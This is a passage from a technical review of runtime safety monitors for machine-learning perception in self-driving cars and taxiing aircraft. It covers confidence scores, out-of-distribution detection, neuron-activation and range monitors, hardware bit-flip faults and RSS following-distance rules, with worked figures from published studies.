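DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a separate output *c*, between 0 and 1. They compare it to an exam in which students can ask for hints at a small cost, so that the number of hints shows how unsure a student was. During training, the system replaces the network's prediction *P* with *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the true answer. A low *c* moves the prediction towards the truth and reduces the penalty for being wrong.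 Without a price for hints, *c* would fall to 0 for every input, so training also penalises low *c*. The total to minimise is

loss = −ln(*cp* + 1 − *c*) − λ ln *c*

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the true answer, and λ sets the price of a hint.

Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability *p* of only 0.2. If λ is 0.5, full confidence (*c* = 1) gives a loss of 1.61. The lowest possible loss is 0.84, at *c* = 0.42. For any example, minimising the loss gives *c* = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − *p*)), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

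| Price of a hint, λ | Best *c* when *p* is 0.2 | Lowest *p* at which the best *c* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The network is equally wrong about the pedestrian in every row, but *c* ranges from 0.11 to 0.63, so *c* can't be the probability that the answer is right. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm when λ is 0.1 or 0.5, but not when it is 1. These values of *c* are the ideal ones for one training picture. In operation, the network isn't given the true answer and has to estimate *c* from the picture, but training pulls its estimates towards values like these.

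Developers normally choose a budget rather than λ itself, and DeVries and Taylor's system adjusts λ after every training step to keep the average of −ln *c* near that budget. Budgets between 0.1 and 1 made little difference to how well *c* separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures. But they imply a typical *c* in training of 0.90 at one end and 0.37 at the other, so each budget needs its own threshold. Even with the same budget, retraining may change which pictures get low values of *c* and how low those values are, so engineers have to reset the threshold each time. Bloomfield and colleagues also find it hard to justify requiring a fixed amount of uncertainty, since a network whose training pictures are all easy to tell apart should have hardly any.

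If engineers have no unfamiliar pictures to set the threshold with, they can use familiar ones that the network gets wrong. In DeVries and Taylor's tests, this raised the detection error by only one or two percentage points and made the guard more cautious.

The method was a clear advance in 2018. DeVries and Taylor trained three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. Detectors using the learned score accepted 19 to 29 per cent of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 36 to 42 per cent for those using the networks' ordinary probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still includes the method in its comparison.

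Object detectors' scores are even harder to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the confidence score of YOLO, a widely used detector, combines the probability that a box contains an object with how well the box fits. A score of 0.5 could mean that there is definitely a pedestrian in roughly that place, or that the box fits perfectly but has an even chance of being empty.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

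All these methods are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but safety depends on whether the network's answer is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well detecting unfamiliar inputs substitutes for detecting wrong answers. They used networks trained on three collections of small pictures, two of everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of house numbers (SVHN). They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar ones: three of new kinds of object, three of the original pictures brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three of pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 test cases.

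The team first simulated a perfect distribution detector, which rejected every unfamiliar picture and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, it still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of the originals, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

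Guérin and colleagues' brightness example shows how both problems arise. Their network classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The table shows what a perfect distribution detector would do with equal numbers of ordinary and brightened pictures, calculated from the network's accuracy on the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy on brightened pictures | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms on correct answers |
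|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 38% |

At a factor of 2, four in five alarms occur when the network is working correctly, and a quarter of the network's errors raise no alarm. The result also depends heavily on the share of pictures that are brightened. If only one in ten were brightened, the same perfect detector would catch just 26 per cent of the errors. A car on its usual roads encounters mostly familiar inputs, so most of its detector's errors may well be on familiar inputs too.

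The team then compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box, which records the normal range of a network's internal activity, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar pictures. A developer who chose a guard by its score for unfamiliar pictures could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. Guérin and colleagues also found that a guard improves slightly when its training data excludes pictures that the network gets wrong. With this change, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77 per cent of errors, up from 75 per cent.

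### Why distribution checks are still worth having

The best argument for keeping distribution checks is that they can detect conditions that the evidence in the safety case doesn't cover. Suppose engineers have shown that a network reads 98 per cent of road signs correctly on roads without snow. It may read them as well in snow, but nobody has evidence that it will. Hodge and colleagues write that engineers cannot assume their safety guarantees hold outside the ODD.

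This need remains even when a system has an error detector, because engineers also measured the detector's success rate on particular data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that a system should estimate its likely error and also check whether it can trust that estimate for the current input.

This changes how we should read the false alarms in the brightness example. Guérin and colleagues knew that 80 per cent of the answers were right because every test picture had a label. A car has no such labels, so if its engineers never tested brightened pictures, they cannot know whether the network gets 80 per cent of them right or 38 per cent. Guérin and colleagues partly accept this point, since they recommend including unfamiliar samples when testing how well guards detect errors.

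This argument justifies an alarm but seldom an emergency stop. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a motorway cannot pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar. A distribution alarm is better used to slow the car and prompt the developers to collect more data. The safety case still needs other guards for the network's errors on familiar roads.

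### A guard trained on degraded road signs

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) combines the two aims. Its guard learns how bad conditions must get before one particular network becomes unreliable. In the experiment, the network read German speed-limit signs from pictures 32 pixels wide and identified about 98 per cent of the clean ones correctly.

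The team, mostly at the University of York, added artificial haze and blur to 4,110 pictures. The haze mixes every pixel *x* with a fixed colour *C*, giving (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where ε is the strength of the haze. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The team used five levels of each, including none, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 pictures. They measured the network's accuracy on each combination and labelled all the pictures in that combination with the same action for the car to take.

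| Network's accuracy | Action | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop, or hand over to a person | 3 |

They then trained a second neural network, the guard, to predict the label from a single picture. It labelled 92 per cent of the test pictures correctly. A guard that always chose "drive normally" would have scored 60 per cent, because 15 of the 25 combinations have that label.

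This method handles combinations such as rain at dusk, which separate range checks miss, because the team measured the joint effect of haze and blur. It also bases its alarm on how often the network fails, even though nobody can tell during the drive whether a particular answer is right. But because it responds to conditions and not to individual answers, it treats thick haze as a reason to stop even when the network reads a sign correctly.

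The score of 92 per cent probably overstates how well the guard works. The team split the pictures at random, so versions of the same photograph almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test data. The test also used the same levels of haze and blur as the training. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real haze and blur are uneven and that a car receives a stream of images, not single images. They add that different accuracy limits for the labels could cause more missed dangers or more false alarms.

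The method also requires much more computation as conditions are added. Testing six conditions at five levels each would require generating 64 million pictures from the same 4,110 originals, and retraining the network would mean measuring its accuracy on all of them again.

### Where detection stands in 2026

Most benchmarks still set the detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, then report the share of unfamiliar pictures it wrongly accepts. Researchers call this share the false positive rate, but for a guard it is the rate of missed detections. The other 5 per cent of familiar pictures cause false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a car would get 3,600 false alarms an hour, so it could not act on every alarm even if the guard missed nothing.

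Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a hard test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in a thousand classes. They found 655 pictures whose subject belongs to none of those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of model and detector they tried missed at least 51 per cent of these pictures.

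They also ran one strong classifier, EVA02-L, on older collections of unfamiliar pictures. The table shows its results on four collections, using the best of 21 detectors for each.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection that people checked picture by picture | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave a model trained on pictures and text the correct names of the unfamiliar subjects, it missed only 6 per cent. The model could tell these subjects from the familiar ones, but only because someone had listed them. With names suggested by another language model, it missed about 51 per cent at best. Nobody has solved the problem of drawing up the right list in advance, and for a car the list would have to include everything that might appear on a road.

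General-purpose models have not removed the need for specialised testing either. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, includes a task on almonds. CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, did poorly both at classifying the almonds and at detecting unfamiliar items.

For systems that act over time, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Changes in how the lander responded to its controls were harder, and the detector that did best on them had a trade-off between accuracy and detection delay.

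### Who chooses the unfamiliar data

Researchers usually decide before a test which data count as familiar and which as unfamiliar, as *What Remains OOD?* (2026) observes. This makes guards convenient to test. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that testing a guard is generally easier than testing the network, because a guard gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Engineers may only need to check that it flags pictures they have altered. But a guard that flags artificial blur may not flag snow.

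The choice of data matters even more when developers use unfamiliar examples to build the detector. They normally test it on other pictures from the same unfamiliar collection, which shows that it has not just memorised individual pictures. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested detectors on whole collections that were not used to build them. The table gives their scores for one such detector. Each score is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50.

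| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted detector, same unfamiliar collection | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Fitted detector, new unfamiliar collection | 91.7 | 74.7 |
| Fixed formula, with no fitting to unfamiliar data | 89.1 | 80.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on new collections than a formula that used no unfamiliar data. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Adjusting a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem.

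A simple fitted detector learns the direction in which the unfamiliar examples it was fitted on differ from the familiar data. If a new collection differs in a direction at an angle θ to this, the detector loses a share 1 − cos θ of the separation it could have achieved. Lee and Kang found an average cos θ of 0.42 (a loss of 58 per cent) for features that reveal which class a picture resembles, and 0.91 (a loss of 9 per cent) for features that hide the class.

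Developers can make the test more reliable by keeping whole kinds of unfamiliar input out of training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this for guards that monitor language models. Failures that are unfamiliar to existing guards are hard to find, so the researchers trained new guards on data that contained no examples of the failures in the test.

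Using more test pictures does not remove the effect of which pictures are chosen. With 655 pictures, the margin of error in Rozumnyi and colleagues' results is less than four percentage points, but choosing a different collection changed the same classifier's miss rate from 65 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

Engineers can measure a guard's miss rate for a condition they can name and sample. If a guard misses none of 3,000 independent scenes of real fog, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand such scenes. They cannot sample everything unfamiliar in the same way. Tests on several unseen datasets can reveal a bad guard or help to choose between two, but they do not give a miss rate for the unfamiliar objects the guard will meet on the road. A safety case can therefore state a miss rate for fog below a given visibility, but not for unfamiliar inputs in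 general.

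## Experiments on health guards: reading a model's internal state and stability

Health guards look for signs that the model is "stressed", as Bloomfield and colleagues put it in the Adelard templates. The word can cover at least four different problems:

- The activity inside the network differs from anything that the training data produced.
- The answer flips when the input changes slightly.
- A hardware fault has altered a stored number, so the car is no longer running the network that the engineers tested.
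- The computer is short of time or memory, so a correct answer arrives too late.

Lateness is the easiest of these to detect because it requires only a clock. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) cites an estimate that a self-driving car must process each camera image within 33 milliseconds. A leading object detector of the time needed 25.5 milliseconds, which left 7.5 for everything else. This margin also limits the other health guards, since a guard that reruns the whole network on the same processor will miss the deadline.

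### Attribution-based confidence

Attribution-based confidence measures how easily a model's answer changes. The method comes from *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019).

1. Score the pixels. An attribution method compares the picture with a baseline, such as an all-black image, and divides the difference in the network's output among the pixels. Pixel *j* gets the score *A*<sub>j</sub>.
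2. Divide each score by the pixel's value *x*<sub>j</sub>. The result shows roughly how strongly the output responds to a small change in that pixel.
3. Make altered copies of the picture by setting some pixels to their baseline values. The probability of choosing pixel *j* is |*A*<sub>j</sub>/*x*<sub>j</sub>| divided by the sum of these ratios over all pixels, so the copies mostly differ in the pixels that matter most.
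4. Run the network on every copy and count how many get the original answer. If 83 of 100 copies do, the confidence is 0.83.

Step 3 is necessary because a few pixels usually account for most of the attribution. If the method chose pixels evenly, it would mostly change ones that don't matter, and nearly every copy would agree. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. They added a patch designed to make the network answer "banana". When they blanked the most important pixels, the network's answer went back to "yawl" for many copies. The same treatment did not change the answer for the picture without the patch.

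A score of 0.83 means that the answer stayed the same under 83 per cent of these alterations, not that it has an 83 per cent chance of being right. With only 100 copies, the score is also uncertain by about 0.07 either way. Running the copies one after another at 25.5 milliseconds each would take 2.55 seconds, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 51 metres. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need much more computing power.

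According to Bloomfield and colleagues, attribution-based confidence, unlike a learned confidence score, has the same meaning for every model, so engineers don't have to recalibrate it after retraining. They would still need to measure how often the retrained model is wrong when its confidence score is high.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to classify handwritten digits. About 70 per cent of familiar digits scored above 0.85, but so did 19 per cent of pictures of clothing and 26 per cent of pictures of letters from the notMNIST dataset. A guard with its threshold at 0.85 would therefore miss those pictures of clothing and letters, and would also raise an alarm on about 30 per cent of the digits. Most of those alarms would probably be false, since networks of this kind classify about 99 per cent of such digits correctly.

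The score stays high on an unfamiliar input if every altered copy gets the same wrong label. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this could happen when the network gives the input the same label as the baseline. Every alteration moves the picture closer to the baseline, so in that case the label is unlikely to change.

The effect of the baseline could be especially dangerous in a car. Suppose a network labels a black image "no obstacle" and gives an overturned trailer the same label because it has never seen one. Blanking parts of the trailer makes the image more like the black one, so the network gives the altered copies the same label and the confidence is high. The car therefore also needs an environment guard.

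### Recording which neurons are active

Many vision networks pass each neuron's value through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron is either on (above zero) or off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a guard that checks these on-off patterns. After training the network, they ran the training pictures through it again and, for each class, stored the patterns that correctly classified pictures produced in a layer near the output. In operation, the guard raises an alarm if the current pattern is not among those stored for the class the network has chosen.

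In a simplified example, one neuron responds to wheels, a second to a windscreen and a third to handlebars, although real neurons seldom have such neat meanings. A typical car activates the first two, giving the pattern 110, while a scooter might activate the first and third, giving 101. If the network labels the scooter "car", the guard raises an alarm because 101 is not in the list of patterns for cars.

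Accepting only exact matches would cause many false alarms, so the guard also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. With a tolerance of one, it accepts 110, 010, 100 and 111, and still rejects the scooter's pattern. With a tolerance of two, it is almost useless because it accepts seven of the eight possible patterns, including the scooter's. The same tolerance is much more selective in a larger layer. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, and only 821 of them are within a tolerance of two of any one stored pattern.

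The team tested one network on handwritten digits and another on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they built the guard only for stop signs and monitored the quarter of the layer's neurons that most influenced the answer. The table shows the share of all test pictures that the guard flagged, calculated from their published rates.

| Tolerance | Digits: right answers flagged | Digits: wrong answers flagged | Stop signs: right answers flagged | Stop signs: wrong answers flagged |
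|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.84% | 0.82% | 29.6% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.44% | 12.1% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.41% | 0.19% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 2.1% | 2.5% |

For stop signs, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 removed 93 per cent of the false alarms, and the guard missed only about a quarter of the errors it had caught before. For digits, raising it from 0 to 2 removed 94 per cent of the false alarms, but the guard missed 77 per cent of the errors it had caught before. Given the digit network's error rate of 1.19 per cent, the guard caught 69 per cent of all its errors at a tolerance of 0 and 16 per cent at a tolerance of 2. A tolerance that suits one network may therefore work poorly for another. The stop-sign result may also be based on very few pictures, since the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 240, in which 2.5 per cent is six errors.

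Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that this kind of guard should be easier to certify than a statistical detector, because every pattern it reports as new really is new. That is true, but a new pattern does not necessarily mean the model's answer is wrong. In the best case in the table, only 55 per cent of the alarms were for errors.

### Recording the range of each neuron

An on-off pattern ignores how active a neuron is. Range monitors record the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training data, add a small buffer, and raise an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside its range. Outside-the-Box, which did well in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, is a range monitor.

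Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial that a single range can include values that never occurred in training. If a neuron takes values between 0 and 2 on daytime pictures and between 8 and 10 on nighttime ones, its range is 0 to 10, and the guard accepts a value of 5. One remedy is to sort the training pictures into clusters and record separate ranges for each.

Monitoring many neurons also produces more false alarms. If each of 100 neurons left its range on 0.1 per cent of familiar pictures, independently of the others, at least one would be out of range on 9.5 per cent of pictures. The tutorial describes a version that tolerates a few violations. Allowing two violations would cut the false-alarm rate in this example to about 0.015 per cent, but real neurons often respond together, so the benefit would be smaller.

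Some range monitors set their limits at three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, 0.3 per cent of them fall outside those limits. The tutorial instead recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape but guarantees only that no more than 11 per cent fall outside. An engineer who wrongly assumes a bell curve could therefore underestimate a single neuron's false alarm rate by a factor of up to about 40.

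Small disturbances also cause false alarms, since a little camera noise can push a neuron across a boundary. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) accounts for this when building the monitor by using bands of values that allow for small shifts in an earlier layer. It can also divide each neuron's values into four intervals instead of two (on and off).

### Catching hardware faults

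Range checks are much better at detecting damaged hardware than at detecting mistakes the network has learned. Radiation, unstable voltage and ageing can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

Most bit flips do little harm because of the way computers store numbers. A common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and 23 for its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last of the 23 digit bits changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the weight to 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A value that large spreads through the network and can overwhelm the other values, but it is very easy to detect.

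Chen and colleagues' method, Ranger, records the normal range of values in selected layers and resets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. In one test, a single fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47. With Ranger, the angle was 156.91 degrees. Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that corrupted the output from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent across the image classifiers, and from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent in the driving networks.

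Ranger saves time by combining the guard with the recovery action. Running a 25.5-millisecond network again after an alarm would take the total to 51 milliseconds, when only 33 are available. Resetting a value instead added about 0.5 per cent to the computation.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how well such limits work as an alarm. They put 500 random faults, one at a time, into the weights of three image classifiers and ran 1,000 pictures with each fault. In one of the classifiers, ResNet-50, about 99.7 per cent of the alarms on usable outputs flagged answers that the fault had made wrong. When every value stayed in range, the fault made only about 5 answers in 100,000 wrong. The alarm was less precise for faults in temporary results, especially in the other two networks, because a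 value could leave its range without changing the answer.

These figures describe networks that already have a fault, but faults are very rare in service. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a classifier called VGG16, values exceeded the limits on 5 of 50,000 pictures with the hardware working properly. At 20 pictures a second, that rate would give about seven false alarms an hour, and nearly every alarm would be false. False alarms hardly matter if the guard only resets the value to its limit, which did not reduce accuracy in their tests, but they would be intolerable if every alarm stopped the car.

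A limit cannot repair the infinite or non-numeric results that some faults produce. Geissler and colleagues assume that the system will then repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

How long a fault lasts also affects which check can find it. A damaged weight stays damaged until the system reloads the network, whereas a fault in a temporary result disappears with the next picture. The Adelard templates suggest giving the model simple tasks, such as a test picture with a known answer. This might reveal a damaged weight, but the test would almost never coincide with a momentary fault.

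### Faults inside language models

Researchers have studied hardware faults mostly in image classifiers. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites evidence that errors spread differently through transformers, the type of network used in language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces a tool that flips bits at chosen places and stages while a language model is running, and warns that a single flip can spread and change the final answer. According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), such errors can cause incoherent text, sudden failure and a drift in meaning. The drift is probably the hardest for a guard to catch, because the text may still read normally.

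*BitFlipScope* (2025) finds the damage and repairs it. If an undamaged copy of the model is available, it compares how the two behave, locates the damaged part and replaces its parameters, which fully restores accuracy. Without such a copy, it tests how sensitive the model is to each of its parts, then reduces the influence of the suspect one. This recovered more than 80 per cent of the lost performance.

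A method's success at repairing damaged models does not measure how often it would flag a healthy one. This false-alarm rate has to be very low if the guard checks every step, because a language model produces its answer in small pieces and runs the network again for each. If false alarms were independent, a guard with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per piece would flag 39 per cent of 500-piece answers.

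### Checking for the features a model relies on

In their landing-system study, Valentin and colleagues look for particular features inside the model, whereas an activation-pattern monitor checks for anything new. Their network divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so the team used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring components, called atoms. A sum of at most eight atoms reproduces a patch's description fairly accurately.

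The team then had to separate the atoms that represent runways from those that represent the style of the picture. Their dataset, LARDv2, contains runway approaches from four sources that look different, including a flight simulator and Bing Maps. An atom that is active about equally often in all four probably represents a feature all runways share, such as edges or threshold markings. One that is active mainly in the simulator pictures probably represents the simulator's style, such as how it draws grass. The team ranked the atoms by how much their activity varied between sources and called the half that varied less "contentful" and the other half "stylistic".

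The part of the network that locates the runway's corners placed 82 per cent of its weight on contentful atoms. This is reassuring but doesn't show that the network is accurate. A second version, trained from scratch, placed 80 per cent there, yet its median error on new pictures was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the main version.

The guard adds up the weights of the atoms present in a picture and treats the picture as outside the model's scope unless enough of the right atoms are there. With just 34 of the 512 atoms, 78 per cent of them contentful, it scored a random picture with a runway higher than a random picture without one 96 per cent of the time. An engineer can also see which of these atoms were missing, which is more informative than a single distance score.

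However, the test was easier than the guard's real task. The team made the out-of-scope pictures by cropping the originals so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result therefore shows that the guard can detect whether a picture contains a runway, but not whether it would detect misplaced corners. The network's mean error was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, so some pictures must have had very large errors. Testing the guard on those pictures would show how useful it is in practice.

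Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the four sources may not cover every visual style. If all four showed clear skies, the method could mistake an atom that represents clear sky for one that represents part of the runway. They have also tested only one task and one network design, and have not yet shown that the same atoms appear after retraining.

### Whether a model's own signals can reveal its mistakes

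The main objection to health guards is that they take their signal from the component they are supposed to check. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles from Confiance.ai, a French research programme whose partners include Airbus, Renault and Thales. One is that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the model. A health guard can easily break this rule. If a lorry and a shed activate the same neurons, a guard that reads those neurons will not detect that the network has confused them.

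This also happened with ordinary pictures in the digit experiment. At a tolerance of 0, the guard missed 31 per cent of the network's errors. For each missed error, the monitored neurons had exactly the same on-off pattern as for a training picture that the network had read correctly.

Supporters can reply that a health guard does not need the right answer, which is unavailable while the car is driving. Cheng and colleagues list four indirect ways to look for errors: comparing different sensors, applying physical rules, comparing successive images and examining the network's internal activity. The first three need, respectively, a second sensor, a written rule and earlier images, but a health guard can work with one image from one camera.

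Engineers still need labelled data beforehand. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka used labelled pictures to choose the tolerance, and they had to assume that operating conditions would match those pictures to estimate how many alarms would be for real errors. If conditions change, that estimate may be wrong when the guard is most needed.

The objection is much weaker for hardware faults. A flipped bit does not depend on what the network learned, so a range check does not share the network's blind spots. The check and the network may still share a processor, but engineers can reduce that dependence by running the check on separate hardware.

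For learned mistakes, the errors a health guard misses may also be the more dangerous ones. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong answer seldom causes an accident in a well-designed system, and that persistent errors are a greater risk. A blind spot tends to cause persistent errors because the unrecognised object stays in view and the network makes the same mistake in every frame. A safety case can still give credit for the share of errors a health guard catches in tests, but the argument from possible perfection does not apply to a guard that is known to miss some. For persistent errors, the system needs a check that uses a different source of evidence, such as a radar that detects an obstacle without recognising it.

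## Experiments on behaviour guards: checking outputs and actions against rules

A behaviour guard compares what a system reports or does with rules written by people. Some of these rules come from the laws of motion, which hold whatever the network learned in training.

The simplest rule is a range check. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies such checks to an aircraft that taxies autonomously along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. One check requires the speed to stay between 0 and 5 m/s. It applies only in taxi mode, since it would otherwise forbid take-off.

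A consistency check compares values with each other. At 5 m/s, an aircraft can move three metres sideways in a second only if it points about 37 degrees away from the runway's direction. If the network reports that much sideways movement and a heading error of two degrees, at least one of its estimates is wrong, but the check can't show which.

These rules suit a vehicle's movements better than a network's raw output because a vehicle has inertia. The network's estimate of a heavy aircraft's heading can jump 15 degrees and back within a tenth of a second, which the aircraft itself can't do. The steering controller counteracts brief errors, so He and colleagues let the estimate leave its normal range of −10 to 10 degrees for up to two seconds. Even if the aircraft really pointed 10 degrees off course for two seconds at 5 m/s, it would move only 1.7 metres sideways. A strict range check on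 the raw estimate would raise alarms for harmless jumps and still miss a constant error of four degrees.

### A formula for the safe following distance

The best-known rules for a car's actions come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The model, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into conditions that a computer can check. The aim is that the car never causes an accident, but it may still be in one, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

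One of the rules is not to hit the car in front. The minimum gap is

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub>, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- *a*, the most that the rear car may accelerate during its response time
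- *b*<sub>r</sub>, the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve
- *b*<sub>f</sub>, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as expected while the rear car is still speeding up. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then travels another 44.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

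| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 44 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 54 m |

The rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are. If the guard assumes the front car will brake at 8 m/s² at most and it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 7 m/s. Assuming the worst about every car would avoid this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the gaps would then be too large for traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the assumed values, which would make them a public decision.

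When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A proof by induction, similar to the one for the Simplex architecture, shows that the rear car will then never hit the front car, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than expected. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. Two cars driving towards each other need a gap equal to the sum of their stopping distances, which is about 109 metres with the same figures and both braking at 5 m/s².

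In traffic, the car applies the rule to each neighbour separately and keeps to the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from a fast car behind it while braking for one in front, it could not do both.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, notes that proper responses can be uncomfortable and waste fuel. A car with this guard would therefore be comfortable only if its ordinary driving software kept a larger gap, so that the guard rarely had to act.

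### When the front car is missing from the data

The proof assumes it has the correct positions and speeds of other cars. If perception misses the front car completely, the guard has no gap or front speed to put into the formula, so it finds no violation and lets the car accelerate.

A late detection can be almost as bad. Suppose the front car brakes when the gap is exactly the required 29 metres, and perception detects it a second late. The rear car's response time is effectively 1.5 seconds, for which the formula requires 60 metres. Even if the rear car holds its speed until it brakes, it hits the stopped car at about 12.5 m/s (45 km/h).

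Bloomfield and Rushby see the same weakness in the AI Safety Force Field, which is meant to keep a car from creating unsafe situations, and in REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic laws. Both guards rely on the primary system's own model of the surroundings.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems that can detect any object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of one fatality per billion hours. Two systems that each failed once in about 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. But nobody can feasibly check that assumption for any pair of detectors. The following-distance rule is therefore much better supported than the claim that the sensor data it uses would be reliable enough.

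### Rules about time

Many faults are visible only over several seconds. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about when things happen, with operators such as "always", "until" and "within ten seconds". A monitor turns each statement into a small program that updates its verdict with every new reading. He and colleagues use a monitor called R2U2, which typically runs once or ten times a second, to check rules such as these:

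| Rule for the taxiing aircraft | Problem it detects |
|---|---|
| A heading error above 10° must fall to 8° or less within about ten seconds | A drift towards the edge of the runway |
| The network's heading estimate may leave its normal range for at most two seconds | A lasting error in the estimate |
| Such brief departures may happen at most three times in 20 seconds | An unreliable estimate |
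| The aircraft must get close to the end of the runway within four to five minutes | A failure to make progress |

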